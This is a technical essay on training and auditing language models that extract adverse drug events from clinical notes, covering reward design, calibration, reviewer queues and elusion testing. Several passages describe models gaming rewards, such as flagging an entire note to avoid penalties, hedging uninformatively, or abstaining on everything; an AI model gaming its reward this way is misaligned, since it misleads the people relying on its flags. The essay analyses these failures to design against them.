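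The penalty for a flag has to reflect how much work it gives the reviewer. If the penalty is 1 however much text the flag covers, the model can flag the whole note once and never miss anything. A penalty for each sentence in the flag prevents this. The program also has to subtract 100 for every real event that the model fails to mention, so it needs a list of events that people found in the source text.

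The training method can undo the effect of these penalties. Many recent studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers the same item several times and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The usual version then divides this difference by the spread of rewards in the group, which removes information about how large the penalties were. Suppose half of a model's answers flag a passage and half leave it out. If the event is real, flagging gets a reward of −1 and leaving it out gets −100, which become +1 and −1 after the division. If there is no event, flagging gets −1 and leaving it out gets 0, which become −1 and +1.

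A missed event therefore pushes the model towards flagging no harder than an unnecessary flag pushes it away. For passages with a 5% chance of a real event, unnecessary flags outnumber missed events by 19 to 1, so the model learns to leave these passages out even though the costs clearly favour flagging them. A version of GRPO without the division avoids this problem.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

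Most models already have tendencies from earlier training and testing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

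Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

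The drug safety rewards follow the same formula. Adding 1 to every reward in the table with a charge of 1 doesn't change which decision is best, and gives 0 for a flag, 1 for a correct decision, −99 for a missed event and −4 for a false alarm. A penalty of 99 corresponds to a threshold of 0.99, and a penalty of 4 to a threshold of 0.80. So the model should leave an event out only if it is 99% sure that there is none, but can record one if it is 80% sure. A single penalty for all wrong answers would set the same threshold for both decisions.

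### Rewards for right, wrong and abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the simplest version of this idea: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with search results attached. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, while correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. They also tried other rewards for abstaining:

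| Reward for abstaining | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Wei and colleagues preferred the neutral reward because it gave the largest difference between correct and wrong answers. By that measure, one right answer cancels one wrong answer, which is far too lenient for omissions.

These rewards would also fail on a yes/no question about an adverse event. With a penalty of 1, the threshold for answering is a probability of 0.5, and one of the two answers always meets it, so abstaining is never the better choice. If there is a 30% chance that "wasn't right" describes an event, answering "no event" earns 0.4 on average and flagging earns 0, so the model would learn to omit the remark.

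On open questions, the same rewards can have the opposite effect. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that early in training, many groups of answers contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always earned more reward in those groups. In one setup, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from.

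KARL changes the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one answer in a group is correct, KARL penalises abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer. If none is correct, abstaining earns a point. Training starts with a stage in which half of the data uses an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The table compares the results for Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions, which were not part of the training. The last column counts each wrong answer as 100 units of harm and each abstention as 1.

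| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 55.8% | 0.3% | 43.9% | 4,390 |
| Fixed +1, 0, −1 | 39.0% | 57.0% | 4.0% | 457 |
| KARL | 57.7% | 32.8% | 9.5% | 983 |

Gao and colleagues consider the model with fixed rewards too cautious, and KARL does clearly better on their reliability score. But KARL also gave more than twice as many wrong answers. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 4.4 times as much harm as an abstention, so the cautious model is much better when a wrong answer could mean a missed adverse event.

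KARL's rule also works badly for yes/no questions. A model that guesses at random will give at least one right answer in 99.6% of groups of eight attempts, so the rule would nearly always penalize it for abstaining.

When one of KARL's tests used the right-or-wrong reward for the whole first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because training can't reward an action the model never takes. An extraction model should therefore learn to flag ambiguous text from supervised examples before reinforcement learning begins.

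### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being honest. Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier term from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose "no event" has a 70% chance of being right. A model that states 100% confidence earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong, an average of 0.40. A model that states 70% earns 0.91 if right and −0.49 if wrong, an average of 0.49. When the stated confidence matches the chance of being right, the average reward is the square of that chance, so the model also gains by choosing the likelier answer.

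Log loss would not work here. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and honestly reports it would receive an average reward of about −0.19, while one that deliberately answers wrong and states zero confidence would receive 0.

On the questions with missing paragraphs, the calibration error was 0.03 with the Brier term and 0.37 with ordinary reinforcement learning, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21 with the Brier term and 0.46 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The untrained model's error was 0.40, so ordinary reinforcement learning had made calibration worse.

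Later work supports this. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On factual questions, its calibration error matched that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method of Damani and colleagues by also using the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

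The Brier term has almost no effect near the threshold of 0.01. If the true probability of an event is 0.02 and the model's stated confidence implies 0.001, this error lowers the expected reward by only 0.00036 of a point, yet the passage goes unreviewed. The AUROC on the questions with missing paragraphs was only 0.69, so the model's confidence often failed to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A team that uses this reward still has to set the lower threshold by counting missed events on labelled notes.

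### Reinforcement learning on radiology reports

*ChestPheNoT* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to the doctor's note. Its models read radiology reports and list up to 13 findings, each marked present, absent or uncertain, with a quotation as evidence. The researchers first used supervised training on 22,000 machine-labelled reports, then GRPO without the division by spread.

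Most of the reward came from the average of precision and recall over the findings, and a smaller part came from valid formatting. An empty list is validly formatted, so it would have earned some reward even when the report contained findings. The researchers prevented this by giving empty lists zero reward in those cases.

The reward treats omissions and false alarms almost equally. Suppose the correct record for the doctor's note has four entries. Leaving out the husband's remark gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, for an average of 0.875. Recording all four and inventing a fifth gives a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, for an average of 0.90. The omission lowers the reward by 0.125 and the false alarm lowers it by 0.10, a ratio of 1.25 instead of 20. A drug safety team could keep the rest of the design and replace this part with its own penalties for omissions and false alarms.

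Reinforcement learning made little difference. For the largest model, it raised the F1 for findings that were present from 82.3 to 84.6 on reports from another institution and left the score unchanged at 84.2 on reports like those in training. Supervised training mattered far more. Without it, the same model scored 54.1 on the other institution's reports.

The model still handled uncertain findings poorly. At the other institution, it recovered only 12.5% of them with the right status and evidence that an AI judge accepted. A model about 23 times as large, given a prompt and one example, recovered 11.1%. Part of the problem was that human annotators labeled words such as "stable" as uncertain and the judge did not. But uncertain findings also made up only 9.8% of the training records, and the reward gave them no extra weight.

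The final step probably dropped some findings as well. The system ran each report five times and kept a finding only if it appeared in at least three runs. If a doubtful event has a 40% chance of appearing in each run, that rule keeps it 32% of the time, while flagging anything found in at least one run would catch it 92% of the time.

### Too many flags, or empty ones

A model that flags every passage has a perfect capture rate, so the team also has to check the total cost. In the earlier example of 1,000 passages, the model missed five events, raised ten false alarms and flagged 110 passages, for a total cost of 660. Flagging all 1,000 passages would cost 1,000. This total is a useful standard for any trained model, but it is not easy to beat because ten missed events alone would cost as much.

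A model's average score can also rise while its performance on high-risk patients gets worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded only for the outcome and learned to gather information before diagnosing. Its overall score rose from 0.251 to 0.285, but its score on high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The test included only two high-risk cases, so the fall is weak evidence, but it is a reason to penalize errors on serious events more heavily in training.

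A model can learn to hedge so routinely that its hedges carry no information. If 100 of 1,000 passages contain an event, a model that gives every passage a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help a reader find the 100. Labeling every passage "possible" has the same problem. One check is to follow up a sample of entries and see whether events marked "present" turn out to be real more often than those marked "possible". The model's reasons for its flags also need checking, because a reward that only counts flags gives it no incentive to explain them properly.

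### Omissions in the training labels

A model learns to miss the events its annotators missed. Suppose one kind of vague remark describes a real event 30% of the time, but annotators notice only one in 30 of those events. The labels then imply a probability of 0.01, and the model will rarely flag such remarks. Giving missed events more weight doesn't help much, because the weight applies only to events that annotators labelled. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse by penalizing the model by 5 for recording a real event that the annotators missed, or by 1 for flagging it.

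Machine-made labels also have gaps. In Yu and colleagues' training data, one program supplied the findings and a large language model supplied the quotations. If none of the quotations for a finding matched the report exactly, the researchers dropped the finding. The report stayed in the training data if it had other findings, so the model would have learned to skip the dropped one.

Before training, someone should therefore reread the passages where a model detects an event but the labels record none. If there are too many to check, the team can exclude the unchecked ones from the loss. This is a good way to handle passages that nobody has read carefully, but a poor way to handle those in which a doctor states doubt.

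### Caution on new kinds of document

A model that learns to flag ambiguity in one kind of text may not do so in another. Yu and colleagues' largest model had an F1 of 89.8 for status on reports like those in training, but 58.7 on reports from the other institution. Some of the drop came from a different labelling scheme. Uncertain findings were also more common in the reports the model handled worse, at 26% compared with 13%.

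Training can instead make a model far too cautious. Wei and colleagues tested a model trained on supervised examples to answer "I don't know" to factual questions beyond its knowledge. On school mathematics problems, it abstained 91.3% of the time and solved 2.4%, compared with 83% before this training. The model trained with the +1, 0, −1 rewards abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

A team can look for both problems by leaving one kind of document out of training, as Yamin and colleagues did with five of their 20 subject areas. For example, it could train on doctors' letters and scanned forms and then test on patients' emails. The test needs clear passages as well as ambiguous ones, because a model that flags every email would otherwise look safe. If the model misses more events in the emails, the team should add labelled emails to the training data, then retrain the model and test it again.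 Until then, a person should read every email in full.

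## Sending flagged passages to human reviewers

A team can read every email in full while a product is new, but it can't read every note in a hospital archive. Flags are meant to reduce this reading. The reduction depends as much on how rare the events are as on how good the model is.

### Precision when events are rare

*Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (Zitu, Manne and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 studies. In one of them, a language model found about 95% of severe reactions to cancer immunotherapy and correctly cleared about 94% of the hospital admissions without such a reaction, but only 15.2% of its positive answers were right.

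The original study is *Enhancing Precision in Detecting Severe Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2024), by Sun, Heemelaar and colleagues. Reviewers had individually reviewed 7,555 admissions and attributed 2.0% of them to colitis caused by the treatment, 1.1% to hepatitis, 0.8% to inflammation of the heart and 0.7% to inflammation of the lungs. The comparison was retrospective, using admissions from 2011 to 2023, although the 2025 review calls it prospective. The result therefore doesn't show how the model would handle notes as they arrive.

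Hepatitis is the closest of the four to the liver result in the doctor's note. In 10,000 admissions with the same rate of hepatitis, a model with 95% sensitivity and 94% specificity would produce:

| | Hepatitis | No hepatitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 105 | 593 | 698 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,297 | 9,302 |
| Total | 110 | 9,890 | 10,000 |

Precision is 105 of 698, or 15%. The model is wrong about only 6% of the admissions without hepatitis, but there are 90 times as many of those as admissions with it. In general,

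precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If the model handled every reaction equally well, its precision would be 24% for colitis and 10% for inflammation of the lungs. Its precision would be 94% for incoming case reports in which half the passages describe an event. The same model can therefore send reviewers mostly false alarms from an archive but work well on a company's incoming mail.

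Some of the apparent mistakes were probably real events. Kerry Reynolds, the study's senior author, told The ASCO Post that the model had identified cases the manual review missed. Zitu and colleagues report an adjusted specificity of 97.6%, which appears to count such cases as correct. At that specificity, unnecessary flags would fall from 593 to 237 and precision would double to about 31%.

A team could also raise precision by giving the model only the notes of patients who have a relevant diagnosis code. In *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models on clinical notes*, Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 309 cancer patients who already had a code for the disease. The models' precision was about 14 percentage points higher than that of a leading rule that uses insurance claims. But this filter excludes every patient without a code. In Sun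 and colleagues' study, codes found only 68.7% of the severe reactions, and at that rate the filter would lose about 34 of the 110 hepatitis cases.

### Hours of review

Sun and colleagues estimated that a person needs 15 minutes to review an admission, while the model took 9.53 seconds. Reading all 10,000 admissions would take a person 2,500 hours. Reading only the 698 flagged ones would take about 175 hours, or about 100 minutes for each hepatitis case found.

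Reviewers should read the higher-scoring flags first because the 15-day reporting period may already be running. If the higher-scoring half contains 90% of the real events, reviewers would find 94 cases in the first 87 hours and about ten in the last 87. They should still read the lower-scoring half, because one in 33 of those flags would be real, and a flag is worth reviewing if it has a one in 100 chance of being real.

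Grouping repeated flags saves time. If a third of the flags repeat a passage copied from an earlier note, a reviewer reads 465 groups instead of 698 flags, and reading the groups takes about 116 hours. The screen should still show every mention in the group, because otherwise a reviewer who dismisses last year's rash may also dismiss a new one.

Two levels of review can save more time. Suppose a first reader spends three minutes on each flag and forwards 98% of the real events and 30% of the other flags. A second reader then spends 15 minutes on each of the 281 forwarded flags.

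| Arrangement | Hours | Hepatitis cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Read every admission | 2,500 | 110 |
| Read every flag | 175 | 105 |
| Rank the flags and stop halfway | 87 | 94 |
| Group the repeated flags | 116 | 105 |
| Two levels of review | 105 | 103 |

The table assumes that every reviewer except the first reader in the last row never overlooks anything. The two-level arrangement depends heavily on that first reader. It saves 70 hours, equivalent to about 280 reviews, but loses two cases, for a total of 200 under the illustrative penalties. If the first reader missed more than about 2.7% of real events, the losses would outweigh the savings.

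### How reviewers miss events

People who seldom see a target become readier to answer "no", so they miss many of the targets that do appear. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms.

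Adding reviewers didn't help in the experiment, where misses at 10% prevalence rose as the groups grew from one person to seven. If three people each miss 51.1% of the targets independently, a majority vote misses 51.6%, because each person is more likely than not to miss a target. Keeping every target that at least one of the three saw would cut misses to 13% if their errors were independent. Their errors are correlated because all the reviewers have adapted to targets being rare, but this rule is still much safer than a majority vote.

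A queue with 15% precision falls between the rate in that experiment and the 20% rate in a second one, in which 290 users of a medical labelling app judged images of cells, 20% of them cancerous. Users received immediate feedback on one image in three. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, individual users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

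Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped, once the researchers combined the answers. With the 20% feedback, pooled yes/no votes from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Pooled probabilities missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%, when the researchers recalibrated them against the feedback images for each person and again for the group. The group recalibration was essential, since individuals missed 58% after the individual recalibration alone.

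A drug safety team could mix old cases with known answers into the queue, half of them containing an event, and tell reviewers immediately whether they got each of these cases right. At the app's ratio, this would add 349 reviews to the 698. The extra reviews would be worthwhile if they helped reviewers catch four events they would otherwise have missed.

These were students and app users looking at pictures. A safety reviewer reading a sentence that names a possible event may do much better. An average flag in this queue has a 15% chance of being real, so recording it without review has an expected loss of 0.85 × 5, or 4.25. Reviewing it has an expected loss of 1, plus 15 times the share of real events that the reviewer misses. If reviewers miss more than about 22%, the team would do less harm by recording every flagged event than by letting them dismiss flags. A first reader should therefore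 need a positive reason to dismiss a flag, such as a plain denial in the text, and should forward anything merely doubtful.

Repeated empty flags may tire reviewers and make them miss more events. In this queue, a reviewer who dismissed everything unread would be right 85% of the time and might not notice the problem for months. Experiments with a few dozen notes can't measure this fatigue, but if it raised the share of events missed from 10% to 30%, reviewers would miss 21 more of the 105 hepatitis cases. At the illustrative penalties, those misses would add three times the total penalty for all 698 reviews. Tracking each reviewer's weekly results on the old cases in the queue would reveal the decline.

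### Showing the model's answer first

Reviewers can also make mistakes by trusting the model too much, which researchers call automation bias. The most relevant recent experiment is in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen clinical trial staff each read 20 notes and graded the severity of six kinds of immunotherapy reaction. They read a random selection of the notes with a model's labels already filled in and the rest unaided.

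| | Unaided | Model's labels filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per note | 428 seconds | 242 seconds |
| Notes with all six current grades right | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| Single current grades right | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Agreement between readers, first set of notes | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Agreement between readers, second set | 0.51 | 0.82 |

The agreement measure is Krippendorff's α, which, like κ, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement rose sharply, but accuracy improved only a little, and the gain in single grades could easily be due to chance. If the labels had made people better readers, accuracy should have risen more. It seems more likely that readers agreed because they had accepted the same labels, including some wrong ones. Gallifant and colleagues also think readers anchored on the model's suggestions, but their experiment could not distinguish useful consistency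 from complacency. Readers' confidence in their own labels rose from 3.1 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

Anchoring does more damage when the model gets worse in use. Over three months, the model's severity grades matched the human review in only 62% of 884 new notes.

An independent reading took about three minutes longer per note in this experiment, but it gives the reviewer a chance to find what the model missed. The reviewer should then compare their findings with the model's, because the model also finds things that people miss, as it did in Sun and colleagues' study. Three extra minutes for each of the 698 flags would add 35 hours, equivalent to 140 reviews. Preventing two missed events would justify the extra time. If a team doesn't have time to do this for every flag, it could keep independent reading for flags where the possible event would be serious.

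### Omissions outside the flags

A reviewer who sees only the flagged words can't notice an omission elsewhere. Suppose the model flags the husband's "wasn't right" but drops the liver blood test result a few words away. Showing the whole note lets the reviewer see the missing result.

Reviewers who can see the full source find some of what the model missed, but far from all. In a small test by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians checked medical summaries against the source text with the help of flags for missing content. The flags covered 56.7% of the true omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3% themselves, or about half of those the system had not flagged. About a fifth of all the omissions went undetected.

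*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects the other published results, which vary widely. In one study with planted errors, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions. In another, 12 radiologists caught 61.8% on average, but those omissions consisted of missing words that a reader could detect from the report alone.

A second model may miss omissions if it does the first reading, even though it doesn't get tired. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of asking a model to check a clinical note against its source conversation. Each model scored a flawed note and a correct version of it, and the researchers counted how often the flawed note scored lower, with 50% as chance. It did so 79% to 94% of the time when facts had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when facts had been omitted.

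The model performed better when it first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. But the two best versions still flagged only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and neither worked when the note still mentioned the omitted fact elsewhere. A second model can help remove false entries, but its approval is poor evidence that a record is complete.

Some ordinary review of long hospital records has to continue alongside the flags, because nobody can reread everything around each flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated review with and without unflagged cases for errors in US food benefits. When the share of in-principle detectable errors that the AI flagged dropped from 80% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that met their target fell to 17 if people reviewed only the flagged cases, and to 25 if they also reviewed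 others. The simulation did not cover medical text, but the reason for the difference applies there too, since ordinary review can find errors in cases without a flag.

### What a useful flag shows

*"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues, 2026) describes an extraction tool built over eight months with nine clinical researchers and data analysts from seven cancer research teams. From the earliest mock-ups, the users asked for highlighted source phrases, and they found them extremely useful. They could click on an extracted fact to open the note it came from, and could approve, reject or comment on the fact.

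The study measured what users wanted and did not count the errors they caught. Gallifant and colleagues' participants also valued highlighted evidence, because it let them check a label without rereading the whole note. But highlights can make omissions easier to miss, because they draw the reviewer's eye to what the model has already found. One precaution is to show the highlight within the full note and ask reviewers, before they move on, whether anything else in the note describes harm.

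Users of the tool also had trouble with repeated and conflicting extractions. For cancer recurrence, the model returned many contradictory answers, and the team found no satisfactory way to combine them. A drug safety screen should put conflicting passages side by side and leave the choice to the reviewer. Users also judged some notes more reliable than others, so each passage needs its date, author and document type.

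For the husband's remark, the flag might contain:

| Part of the flag | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | The whole note, with "wasn't right" highlighted |
| Possible event | Unspecified problem on Tuesday |
| Reason for doubt | Vague wording |
| Related entry | Abnormal liver tests, today |
| Suggested question | What happened, and had she started drug B? |
| Choices | Event; no event; ask the doctor; send to a senior reviewer |
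| Hidden until the reviewer answers | The model's status and score |

A reviewer who chooses "no event" should have to give a reason. Zitu and colleagues suggest short codes for pharmacists, including "not drug-related" and "insufficient evidence". These may suit a pharmacist deciding whether to change a prescription, but neither should close a flag in pharmacovigilance, where suspicion is enough to report an event and missing evidence is often a reason to ask for more information.

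Reviewers will still disagree. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether an automated checker's flags were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One reviewer's dismissal of a possible serious event is therefore weak evidence, so a second person should read the passage without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

### When to ask the reporter

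A question is worth sending to the doctor if nobody on the team can answer it from the source and the answer could change the record. The question about the husband's remark meets both conditions.

Rereading often doesn't help because the source lacks the necessary facts. Gallifant and colleagues found that most grading errors came from the middle grades of severity, and they attributed this partly to incomplete notes. Colitis notes left out how often the patient had gone to the toilet, and hepatitis notes didn't show how the blood results had changed over time. The doctor's note similarly gives no liver result from before drug B.

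It makes sense to put all the questions about a patient into one message, so the doctor can supply the earlier liver result and explain the husband's remark in the same reply. An open question is better than "Was she confused?", which suggests an answer. The liver result already supports a valid case, so the company shouldn't delay the report to wait for a reply. If no answer comes, the remark stays "unclear" rather than becoming "no event".

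### Should every suspicion enter the database?

Reviewers' decisions also depend on what the safety database is for. Some people in drug safety want it to include every suspicion, because a single case rarely proves anything and a rare harm may produce only a few reports. Others argue that too many poor reports hide the real signals.

Evidence from hospital records partly supports the first view, since it shows that waiting for firm documentation loses many events. In Sun and colleagues' study, diagnosis codes, which are what a hospital has formally recorded, missed 31% of the severe reactions.

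But false entries also cause harm. Larghero and colleagues projected how misclassified cases would weaken the apparent link between a drug and lung disease. For example, suppose a drug raises the risk of hepatitis from 1% to 3%.

| What enters the database | Rate with the drug | Rate without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every real event and nothing else | 3.0% | 1.0% | 3.0 |
| Two-thirds of real events, no false ones | 2.0% | 0.67% | 3.0 |
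| Everything flagged at 95% sensitivity and 94% specificity | 8.7% | 6.9% | 1.3 |

Losing a third of the events at random leaves the ratio unchanged, although it is based on fewer cases. Recording every flag without review brings the ratio close to 1. The second camp is therefore right about studies that compare rates between groups of patients.

The result changes if omissions are not random. Doctors may hedge more about a new drug than about a familiar one. If a model misses half of the events with the new drug and none of the others, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. Analysts who use a database of case reports also read individual cases, and they can't read the ones the model omitted.

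Vague entries can mask a signal in such a database too. Suppose 5% of the reports on drug B (10 of 200) mention liver injury, compared with 1% for other drugs. If an over-inclusive extraction model then adds 300 reports of "Malaise" based on remarks like the husband's, the share falls to 2%, only twice the rate for other drugs. If every company's reports gained vague entries at the same rate, the comparison would hardly change. The risk is greatest when only one company, or one patient support programme, starts to record them.

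Neither problem is a reason to discard the suspicion, because the database can keep the entry with its status and the analyst can run the search twice, first with only the events marked "present" and then with the "possible" and "unclear" ones added. An excess that appears only in the second search is a reason to follow up the added cases. If an excess appears only in the first, the vague entries may be hiding a signal in the second.

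## Auditing for missed events

Reviewers and analysts don't see events that the model failed to record or flag, so the team has to search for them. Before launch, the team can test the model on documents in which people have already marked the events. After launch, it can read samples of what the model discarded.

### What a perfect score shows

Drug companies have to screen the medical literature for adverse events. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues at GSK tested a commercial language model on 89 abstracts that a specialist had already assessed. The model identified all 25 abstracts that contained an adverse event and flagged none of the other 64.

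That is a good result, but 25 events are too few to show that misses are rare. A model with a true miss rate of 11% would still find 25 events in a row about one time in 20. With no misses in n events, the binomial bound used earlier for thresholds simplifies, at 95% confidence, to

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. The GSK model also had a perfect score on two other questions, with these bounds:

| What the model had to find | Number, all found | Miss rate still possible |
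|---|---|---|
| Adverse event | 25 | 11% |
| Pregnancy information | 7 | 35% |
| Potential safety signal | 29 | 10% |

If a company's searches turn up 1,000 abstracts with events each year, a model that passed this test could miss more than 100 of them.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because 64 correct "no" answers are compatible with a rate of up to 4.6%. Events appeared in 28% of the abstracts in this sample. If they appeared in only 1% of a company's search results, a false alarm rate of 4.6% would mean that just 18% of the model's positive answers were right.

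The labels came from one earlier assessment, so if the specialist and the model had both overlooked an event, the test would have counted the model's answer as correct. Glaser and colleagues also don't say whether they wrote their prompts using the same 89 abstracts. CIOMS advises developers to settle every design decision before they first see the test set. A prompt adjusted to fix a miss in the test set will pass the test even if it still misses events in other texts.

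The model got through the batch in 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 890 minutes for a person. Glaser and colleagues see an opportunity to move away from reading everything by hand, but that would need a larger test. If the model missed none of 299 events, the upper bound on its miss rate would fall to 1%. The test should also include events that appear only in tables, because the model's summaries of full articles had errors in five of 89 cases, all caused by complex tables.

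### Building a test set with enough events

If one medical note in 100 describes an event, a team would have to label about 30,000 random notes to collect 299 events. Some tasks would require far more labeling. In an example from CIOMS, a tenth of the reports in a database of a million have a duplicate, yet only one in ten million randomly chosen pairs would be duplicates.

Auditors usually enrich the test set with documents that are likely to contain an event, such as old case reports or notes found by a word search. CIOMS warns that this can make recall look too high, because the events that are hardest for a model to find are also less likely to get into the test set. For example, a search for "?" and "suspected" would find the doctor's note because of the liver result, but would miss a note whose only event is described as "wasn't right".

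Choosing documents by something other than their wording helps auditors find missed events. For example, the team can use a hospital's laboratory system to list patients with abnormal liver results, then pull whatever those patients' doctors wrote that week. Old follow-up calls also help, since they show which vague remarks described real events. Part of the test set should still be a random sample, in case the other methods all overlook the same kind of note.

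The documents also need to vary in source, reporter and drug. CIOMS points out that test results will overstate the model's performance if the training and test sets cover the same drugs and the model later has to handle others. Testing the model on a few drugs kept out of training shows how it might do on a newly launched one.

An enriched test set no longer has the same mix of events as real documents, so the team has to reweight the results. In this invented example, the test set contains 100 real events of each type:

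| Type of wording | Share of real events in practice | Recorded | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 80% | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| Hedged statement | 15% | 70 | 22 | 8 |
| Vague remark | 5% | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Simple average | | 58.7% | 25.0% | 16.3% |
| Reweighted average | | 87.8% | 8.2% | 4.0% |

The simple average makes the model look much worse than it would be in use. The reweighted miss rate of 4% is the right estimate for the whole stream, but it doesn't show that vague remarks account for half of all misses but only 5% of events. A team should therefore publish the separate rows along with the reweighted total.

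Reweighting needs an estimate of how common each type is, which can come from the random part of the test set. If vague remarks were really 10% of events and plain statements 75%, the overall miss rate would be 6%.

### Reporting four figures together

The gap between the capture rate and recall, 8.2 points in the example, is the share of events that are caught only if someone reads the flags. The flag rate, the share of all passages sent to reviewers, shows how much reading that takes, and precision shows how much of that reading is wasted.

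Any one of these figures can look excellent by itself. The CIOMS report describes an early program for finding duplicate case reports. On vaccine reports, its precision was 95% and it found 77% of the known duplicates. On reports about biological medicines, its precision was 100%, but it found only 13% of them. A team that looked only at precision would have preferred the second result. Later versions of the program did much better.

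Use Case A in the same report is closer to the doctor's note. A drug company had GPT-4 fill in case records from source documents, and four experienced staff processed cases with or without the pre-filled fields. The model extracted an average of 69.4 data points per case, and people had to correct 2.4 of them. The company estimated that this saved 39% of the time, or about 20 minutes per case. The model's answers matched the expected ones in 85% to 100% of cases for clinical studies, but in as few as 60% for some fields from patient support programmes.

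These figures are averages across all types of field, and CIOMS gives no separate figure for missed events. A record with 69 correct fields and no mention of the liver result would still score high. The company had people check every case, so the model was not the last safeguard.

Estimating precision and recall requires different samples. To estimate precision, CIOMS suggests running the model on a random sample of ordinary documents and checking everything it highlights. This takes little effort, but it can't measure recall because nobody reads the text the model didn't highlight. The team also has to repeat at least part of the check when the model changes.

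Estimating the miss rate for each type of ambiguity takes many more events. If the 25 events in the GSK test had been spread over the eight types described earlier, each type would have had about three. Even if the model had found all three, its miss rate for that type could still be 63%. Showing that the miss rate is no higher than 5% for each type takes at least 59 events per type, or 472 in all.

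Someone should also read the individual misses, because some are worse than others. CIOMS gives an example from software that removes patients' names. Leaving "AF" in the text may be excusable, because it could be a person's initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation, but leaving a full name after "Mr" would make users doubt the whole system. For an extraction model, missing "LFTs 3x normal" would be the second kind of error. CIOMS also treats stability as a measure of performance, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model catches an event in three runs out of five, it will sometimes miss that event in use, when it usually runs only once.

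### Reading what the model discarded

A test set can represent only the documents a team thought to collect. Once the system is in use, people can look for omissions directly by reading a random sample of what it discarded.

The method comes from legal document review. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over all its relevant documents, which can mean searching millions of emails. When lawyers began using software to sort documents, they needed evidence that the documents it rejected contained little of importance, so they read a random sample of them. They call the share of relevant documents among those rejected "elusion", and the check an elusion test. Courts generally expect only a reasonable search, so a drug safety team may want a stricter standard.

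Suppose a model discards 100,000 documents, and people read a random sample of 1,500 of them and find no events. The upper bound on the share of discarded documents with a missed event is about 3/1,500, or 0.2%, which is 200 documents. If the system found 1,000 real events in the same period and each missed document contains one event, its capture rate could be as low as 1,000/1,200, or 83%.

| Events in the sample of 1,500 | Best estimate of events missed | Upper bound | Capture rate, best estimate | Capture rate, lower bound |
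|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 100% | 83% |
| 1 | 67 | 316 | 94% | 76% |
| 3 | 200 | 517 | 83% | 66% |

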